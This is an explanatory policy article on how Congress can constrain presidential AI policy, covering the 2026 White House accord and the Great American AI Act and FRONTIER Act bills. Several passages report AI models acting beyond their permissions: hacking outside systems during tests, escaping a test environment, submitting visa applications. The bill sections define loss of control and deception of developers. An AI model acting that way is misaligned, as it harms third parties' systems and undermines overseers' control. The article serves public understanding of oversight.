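# How Congress can check the president on frontier AI safety: bills, budgets and oversight

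## How Congress can bind a president, and what the executive branch does on AI

Congress writes federal law, and the executive branch, headed by the president, carries it out. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most federal policy on these models has come from the executive branch. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have set it largely by executive order, and the Commerce Department has tested new models under voluntary agreements with companies. In 2026 the Trump administration also reached a nonbinding safety accord with six AI companies and issued an export-control letter that took two models offline.

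Lawmakers worry most about catastrophic risk, their term for mass harm such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a major cyberattack, or people losing control of a model. A president can set policy on that risk quickly and without a vote in Congress, but the same president or the next one can drop it just as quickly. Congress can codify an executive policy, meaning write it into statute so that no later president can end it by order. It can also limit or block the policy. The number of votes it needs depends on which of these it tries and whether the president agrees.

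### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Many bills that clear a committee still never reach the floor, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. (The service is Congress's own nonpartisan research office.)

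In the House, the majority party's leaders choose what comes to a vote. They put most bills through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. They send contested bills through the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, and those bills then need only a simple majority. A united majority can therefore pass almost any bill it wants.

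Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, because its rules don't let a simple majority end debate. Opponents can therefore delay the final vote indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes a separate vote, called cloture, which needs the support of three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of its 100 members, so in practice 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. After cloture, debate can run for up to 30 more hours, and then a simple majority can pass the bill.

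The ways around the 60-vote threshold don't help much here. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only 51 votes, but strict limits on content make it poorly suited to safety rules. A Senate majority could also abolish the threshold by setting a new precedent. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, thinks the Senate is unlikely to settle that question before the 2028 election, because Trump could veto whatever a bare majority passed.

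Both chambers must pass a bill with identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill usually becomes law, though an adjournment of Congress can prevent that. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the other chamber doesn't vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*. Neither chamber has to hold an override vote.

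By mid-2019 Congress had overridden only 111 of the 2,576 vetoes since 1789, or 4.3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*. This rate understates the veto's power, since Congress usually bargains with a president who objects before sending him a bill. The veto's effect is strongest on bills about presidential power itself. A bill that gives an agency a task the president approves of needs 60 senators, while one that takes away a power he is using probably needs 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

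### Who controls Congress

A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and go back to committee, according to Emory Libraries' research guide. This happened to a bill on AI innovation and accountability that Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, got through committee in the 118th Congress. In September 2026 Thune, by then the majority leader, was still working with her on an unreleased successor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). AI bills still pending in the 119th Congress will die when it ends in early January 2027.

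Party control has changed with each of the last two elections. For the first two Congresses in the table, the seat numbers come from the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* and its *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). For the incoming one they come from Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, and Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

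| Congress | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118th (2023–2024) | Biden | Republican, 220 to 211 (December 2024) | Democratic, 51 to 49, with four independents on the Democratic side |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Trump, from 20 January 2025 | Republican, 220 to 212 (May 2025) | Republican, 53 to 47, with two independents on the Democratic side |
| 120th (2027–2028) | Trump | Democratic, at least 260 of 435 (two races open on 4 December 2026) | Democratic, 56 to 44, with two independents on the Democratic side |

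The new majority's 56 senators are enough to pass a bill, but they need four Republicans for cloture, which forces a vote. To override a veto with every member voting, the majority needs 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

Getting from four Republican votes to 11 may be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more, because so few senators sit near the center. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute said that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable, particularly for proposals that return authority from the presidency to Congress. Both were speaking about legislation in general, not predicting that Republicans would break with Trump over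 AI.

### Four tools and what each can do

Congress checks the executive branch mainly through statutes, appropriations, oversight and Senate confirmation. Oversight and confirmation votes don't require the president's approval, but statutes and appropriations need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

Congress can do the most by passing a statute. It can create an office and fix its duties, order an agency to act by a certain date, forbid a practice, or take back a power an earlier Congress gave the president. A statute can also put duties on private companies, which is why proposals for mandatory safety audits or licenses come as bills. It binds later presidents until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

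The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the Senate pass a resolution overturning a recent agency rule by simple majority, with no filibuster. But the president can veto the resolution, and the act does not apply directly to a president's own actions. It is nearly useless against an executive order or a voluntary agreement with a company.

An appropriation is a law that provides money, and under the Constitution no agency can spend without one. An authorization, by contrast, lets an agency act and names a sum but provides no money. Congress can give an office more than the president requested, or nothing. It can also attach a rider, a policy condition that often bars the use of funds for a stated purpose.

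Spending bills face the same filibuster and veto as other bills, but much of the government has to stop work without them. The president therefore needs Congress to pass something every year, which gives members a chance to bargain. However, a rider normally lasts only as long as the funding it comes with, so its supporters have to get it passed again the next year.

Oversight means hearings, requests for documents and subpoenas, which are formal demands for testimony or records. Committee chairs can start any of these without asking the president, and in January 2027 the chairs will be Democrats. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Stevenson that the new majority will have its most immediate effect through investigations. A committee can use an investigation to reveal what an agency found when it tested a model and whom it told,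 but not to order the agency to test differently.

Only the Senate confirms nominees. Cloture, the vote to end debate, takes a simple majority for nominees, so a majority can approve them, reject them or leave them waiting. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center expects the next Senate to consider almost none of Trump's nominees, apart from negotiated exceptions.

Senate confirmation gives Congress uneven control over AI policy. The Senate must approve the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, and of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, but not the head of the NIST office that tests AI models. Presidents can also fill many vacant posts temporarily with acting officials, so a vacancy rarely ends a policy.

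Adrienne Ramsay, a former congressional and federal budget official, summed up the Democrats' position for Stevenson as "a strong defensive hand" against the executive and "a modest offensive one". Defensive powers are less useful than usual on AI safety, because many critics of the administration complain that it asks too little of AI companies. The Senate can refuse nominees and investigate officials, but it takes a statute to make a company do anything new to its models.

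### Why an executive order is weaker than a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the president. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards 2021), explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them, though lawyers accept that power as part of the office. A particular order has legal force only if the Constitution gives the president the power it relies on or Congress has delegated that power by statute.

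The president can tell federal agencies what to do, within the law, because they are part of the executive branch. Private companies are not, so the government needs a law that allows it to make them file reports, submit to a test or hold back a product. The standard case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

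A valid order has the force of law, but only until a president, Congress or a court undoes it. Presidents routinely undo each other's orders, and they don't need a vote to do it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes one such dispute, over the notices about union rights that federal contractors must post. Bill Clinton issued an order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. Richards notes that Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated. But it would do that by passing a law, which the president who signed the order could veto.

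Biden's AI order shows both limits. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it assigned tasks to agencies, but one part applied to companies. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations were to report to the government on their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had used that much computing.

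Biden could demand those reports only by relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. The demand still depended on his order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). Congress had never written the reporting duty itself into law, so the new administration was free to stop requiring the reports.

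### From the AI Safety Institute to the June 2026 order

The AI Safety Institute, part of Biden's AI policy, outlasted his executive order. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as a body inside NIST, modeled on a similar one in Britain. The institute made agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. Trump's Commerce Department kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

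The testing continued under the new name. CAISI examines models for national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agreements are voluntary, and the Commerce Department created the office without a statute requiring it. The office has survived a change of president, which shows that executive policy can last when officials of both parties find it useful. But because no statute requires the office, the executive branch could change its name, mission and testing without a vote in Congress.

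For more than a year, Trump's AI orders mostly aimed for fewer rules, including a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws. In late May 2026 the White House prepared an order on frontier models, invited AI executives to the signing, and abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Lewis Brisbois called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might hold back innovation.

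The Federal Register published the order, number 14409, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computer systems and software against attack. Section 3 covers frontier models and is quite narrow.

Trump's order gave the job of testing AI models to the Treasury, to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the NSA, and to the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what models can do. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the office that was already testing models.

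The benchmarks measure only advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order gives no specifics on safety testing (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). It also attaches no consequence to a bad result.

Under Section 3, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework, and a company may refuse all of it. Through the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model's release to those partners, which may come well before its public release. The framework sets no minimum period of access.

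Section 3 also contains a disclaimer that it may not be read as authority for a mandatory license, or for any requirement that a company get permission before developing or releasing a model. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under Section 3, but it does not change the government's powers under other laws. The government used one of those powers in the export-control letter of the same month.

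The rest of the order also depends on Congress. Trump could not create a new offense for criminals who use AI to break into computers, so he told the attorney general to give priority to existing fraud and hacking laws. The closing provisions make the whole order subject to existing law and available appropriations. They also rule out any right that a person could enforce in court, so nobody could sue under the order if the agencies never built the testing framework or built it badly.

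Some members of Congress want to put existing AI testing into law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told reporters in September 2026 that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted to "firm it up" in law, Roll Call reported. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a testing program that also covers loss of control. The day before Hawley spoke, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

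## The case for leaving safety to the president and the companies

If the government already has the power over AI companies that Trump described in September 2026, Congress does not need to add binding safety rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Vice President JD Vance also prefer to do without them, for other reasons. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until Democrats take over in January, wants to keep federal AI law light.

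### What supporters of this view argue

Trump relies mostly on punishing misuse after it happens. He has called warnings that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax". After meeting AI executives at the White House on 29 September, he told reporters that the government would "nab" bad actors. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to do this. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump also doubted that outsiders could supervise the companies closely, because the models are "very complex" and hard for anyone to "get into".

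This argument works better for criminals than for malfunctions. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to break into a computer, but whom they should charge when a model does so by itself during a test is less clear. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems that way, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A class action against OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may provide one answer. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though the model acted autonomously, but they are private parties citing a California computer-access law.

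Johnson's main concern is China. He told reporters in September that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that any company wanting to slow down should do so. According to Roll Call, he said a government moratorium would make the United States lose its edge. His argument applies to a moratorium, which most of the bills before Congress would not impose. An audit requirement would take some of a developer's time and money, a much smaller handicap.

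Another problem with letting each company decide when to slow down is that the first to do so loses ground to the others. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blamed these "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions. He said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risk.

Johnson gave another reason after the White House meeting. He said that advances in AI had already "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals that a bipartisan House task force published in December 2024. If a report can go out of date in under two years, a statute might do the same and be much harder to replace.

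At the 29 September event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He had made a fuller case at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because those rules may protect it from smaller competitors.

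Some Republicans accept part of this view but want Congress to legislate later. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected Trump's word "hoax", wants the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress would then write some of the resulting rules into law, with consequences for companies that break them.

### How a waiver would work under the SANDBOX Act

Cruz often cites the Clinton administration's light-touch policy toward the early internet as his model for AI. He has tried to block state AI laws, but he does not oppose all federal legislation, since he is working on the bill that Thune and Klobuchar are negotiating. His own main proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time while officials watch the results.

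The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, would run the program. A company would ask the office to waive or modify a federal rule that hindered its AI product. The application would have to describe the product's expected benefits, its risks to health, safety and consumers, and the company's plan for reducing those risks. The office would then send the application to the agency that enforces the rule.

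The agency would have 90 days to decide, with a possible extension. If it missed the deadline, the office could presume that the agency did not object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, whose director could overrule the agency. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. While it held a waiver, the company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Each year, the office would also tell Congress which rules to consider amending or repealing in light of the waivers.

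The SANDBOX Act makes most sense for fields that agencies already regulate heavily, such as medicine or aviation, where an old rule may assume that a person does the work. It would change little for frontier safety now, because no federal rule makes a developer test a frontier model, so there is nothing to waive. But it would give the White House more discretion relative to Congress, by letting one of its offices suspend rules that agencies made under statutes. If Congress later told an agency to write frontier safety rules, companies might be able to seek waivers from those too, unless Congress exempted the rules.

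### The White House accord

The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. He signed an order the same day telling agencies to use the term, and he asked Congress to put it into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He called the accord "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation.

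Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. (The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each signatory promised "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of it.

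The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord's text, mostly reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), leaves room for Congress: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The people involved disagree about how much that sentence matters. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done and posted that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

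### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), though its leaders keep the powers of their own posts.

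The Force's first action, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the Force has no penalty of its own to back up that warning.

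The charter that the Force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules.

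Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows the idea from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. But FINRA can fine or expel brokers because federal law requires brokers that deal with the public to join it and puts a government agency over it. An AI version based only on the accord would have neither legally required membership nor a government supervisor.

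### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates for two months, until members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and set some. The table combines the original promises with the new dates, which the White House published and Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | What each company promised | Date |
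|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
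| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Most of these dates are for preparation. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or for having the safeguards fully working. The White House says companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also write the minimum standards and choose the auditors, so an auditor could honestly report that a company had met a weak standard.

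The accord has no fine or enforcement procedure for a company that misses a deadline. The White House could criticize the company publicly or look for another law to use against it. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising an audit that never took place, but hiring an auditor a month late is probably not deception.

Companies may still have reason to fear the president after June's export-control letter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) even likens the administration's current approach to a licensing system in which companies need approval before release. If that comparison is right, the accord is stronger in practice than on paper. That strength would come from the president's willingness to use other powers, and companies could not know in advance what would provoke him.

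### Speed, flexibility and permanence

The best evidence for the voluntary route is its speed. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have outside auditors 93 days after signing. By contrast, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Three House members published that bill in early December as a discussion draft, which is text released for comment before formal introduction. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills but call the 18-month delay its biggest problem.

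Voluntary terms are also easier to change, because the companies can revise their standards at their next meeting, while Congress would have to pass another law. But Congress often writes a duty into statute and lets an agency update the technical details by rule. The need for flexibility is therefore a good reason to keep a list of tests out of the law, but a weak reason to have no legal duty to test. Companies can also use that flexibility to loosen a standard that has become expensive.

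Critics mainly object that the companies set the standard and judge their own compliance. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and told colleagues to stop saying "the industry can do what it wants". The accord may also not last beyond Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, although the companies said they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them.

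### What became of the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 Biden's White House announced similar voluntary commitments from seven companies, which also carried no penalties. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made those earlier promises. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, to label AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two promises were about research into AI's risks to society and its benefits. The companies meant to keep these commitments until laws covered the same ground.

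Compliance was uneven. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. A zero means outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its word, but its security may still have been good, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

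Companies also slipped on their promises in small ways. In March 2025, Google released a version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which it described as experimental, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Anthropic removed the commitments from its website the same month. After a watchdog group noticed, the company said it still stood by them.

Even OpenAI's high score was a poor guide to how it handled warnings. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord addresses that kind of failure, since an outside auditor and a board committee could catch a warning that executives ignored. But unlike the 2023 commitments, its four layers include no duty to publish anything, so the public may never learn what the auditors find.

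## The case for federal audits and disclosure under one national rule

Some members of both parties want a statute to settle what the White House accord leaves to the companies. Federal law would require frontier developers to disclose their safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. In return, they would follow one national rule on those subjects instead of separate laws in California, New York, Illinois and any other state that passes one.

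Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put this trade into a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept the displacement of state AI laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan agreed to this after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), mostly because it also covered schools, jobs, research and cybersecurity.

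Three states already require much of what the draft would. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks a federal version would still add a lot, because the Commerce Department can write and enforce detailed rules in a way that no state agency can match. California makes companies publish a safety framework but leaves its quality up to them, and xAI complies with a short, general one. Commerce could set a minimum standard. Illinois requires audits, but the company pays the auditor and no agency specifies the details. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to give their clients the least trouble.

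Bullock assumes that the Commerce Department would do the work, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock replies that the legal powers are worth having before some later event makes officials want to use them.

### What the June draft would require

Coverage under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" with much greater obligations. The state laws have no $50 million minimum, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The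 minimum would exempt a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell, however capable its model.

The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm the model causes by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

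Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain what level of capability the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for that level, and how the results affect its decision to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover the security of model weights and the company's response to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any significant change, publish the new version with its reasons.

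Frontier developers of any size would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. The report would include the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A company could redact trade secrets or security details if it explained why, but it could not knowingly mislead readers about the risk.

Companies must report incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, within 15 days of discovering them. Reportable incidents are theft of model weights, tampering with them, failure of a safeguard, and loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

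### Licensed auditors

The draft's main addition to the state laws is a licensing system for auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. An applicant would give CAISI a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would check that companies fix problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. CAISI could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

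Each large developer would hire one of these auditors every six months. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. It would check whether the company was obeying the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough.

Safeguards count as "good enough" here if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. No settled method exists for doing this, and two honest auditors could easily disagree.

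Auditors would also be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt an auditor, and few firms might take the work. But the immunity removes a financial reason to be careful, so the main incentive left is the threat of losing the license.

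Companies that broke the disclosure or audit rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue to collect the penalties or to get a court order. State attorneys general who opted in to the system could do the same, and would receive copies of the incident and audit reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares this to the Clean Air Act and says it is designed "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure."

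State enforcement is a partial check on a president who does not want to enforce the law. Once the US attorney general sues a company over a violation, the states have to wait, so an attorney general friendly to the company could in principle file a case and pursue it slowly.

The draft's disclosure duties, audits and displacement of state laws would all expire three years after enactment. Companies would have a year to prepare, so the audits would run for about two years unless Congress renewed them.

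### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose the draft has been law for more than a year, and a company that took in $600 million last year finishes training a model above the compute threshold. The company is a large frontier developer, so all of the following apply to it.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, on the company's website | Already due within a year of enactment |
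| Report on the new model | The public, on the company's website | Before or at release |
| Audit report, written by the auditor | CAISI | After each audit, every six months |
| Company's response, with the auditor's signed opinion of it | CAISI | Within 30 days of the end of the audit |
| Account of what the company has fixed | The auditor | Within 14 days of the response |
| Incident report | CAISI | Within 15 days of discovery |
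| Report of imminent danger to life | Law enforcement | Within 24 hours of discovery |

Finishing the model does not by itself trigger any of these. The company could use the model internally for months before publishing a report on it, although its framework would have to explain how it managed the risks of internal use.

If the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate, it tells CAISI what is wrong and what the company should do about it. The company files a response, and the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. If the company has broken its own published framework, it has broken the law, and the government can seek penalties. But the draft has no clear penalty for a company that follows a weak framework and rejects the auditor's advice.

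Bullock considered this a serious gap. The audit section penalizes a company for failing to hire an auditor, withholding records or not filing its response, but not for leaving the problem unfixed. CAISI could order another audit to see whether the company had made the changes. Commerce could also try to close the gap by rule, but Bullock doubts that courts would accept such a broad reading of the department's powers.

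If a violation of the audit section poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor has seven days to refer it to the US attorney general and the participating states, who could ask a court for an injunction. In other cases, the audit would influence companies mainly through embarrassment and lawsuits. The draft leaves ordinary state injury claims in place, and a jury would probably think badly of a company that had ignored a written warning.

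Bullock's other main complaint was that the draft protects employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. A separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect both. The draft would narrow this gap a little by making it illegal to hide an incident or mislead the public about a model's risks, so employees who reported either would be protected. An employee who thought a model was too dangerous would still be unprotected if its risks had been fully disclosed. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that, unlike the draft, California and Illinois require companies to tell employees their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

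Bullock reported that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix both the audit gap and the whistleblower section. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but opposed passing it as written, mainly because its override of state law was too broad. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and House Democrats' own commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

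### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. They kept the rules for frontier developers and dropped the titles on jobs, education and research. News had come out that week that an AI model had escaped its developer's test environment and reached outside systems. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as the kind of incident that companies should have to disclose, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

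The table shows the main differences between the June draft and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), apart from a new emergency power.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest company covered | Over $50 million in revenue last year | Any company above the compute threshold |
| Who must publish a framework | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
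| Who needs a licensed auditor | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | A confidential channel, but no schedule | A summary to the government, normally every three months |
| Audit results | Confidential, apart from aggregate findings | The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
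| Regulator | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No provision |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Most of these changes make the bill stronger. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would now have to report on its models and incidents. Incidents now also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. However, a safeguard failure now counts only if it leads to one of the other listed events. The bill narrows the override of state law to disclosure, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but makes it permanent.

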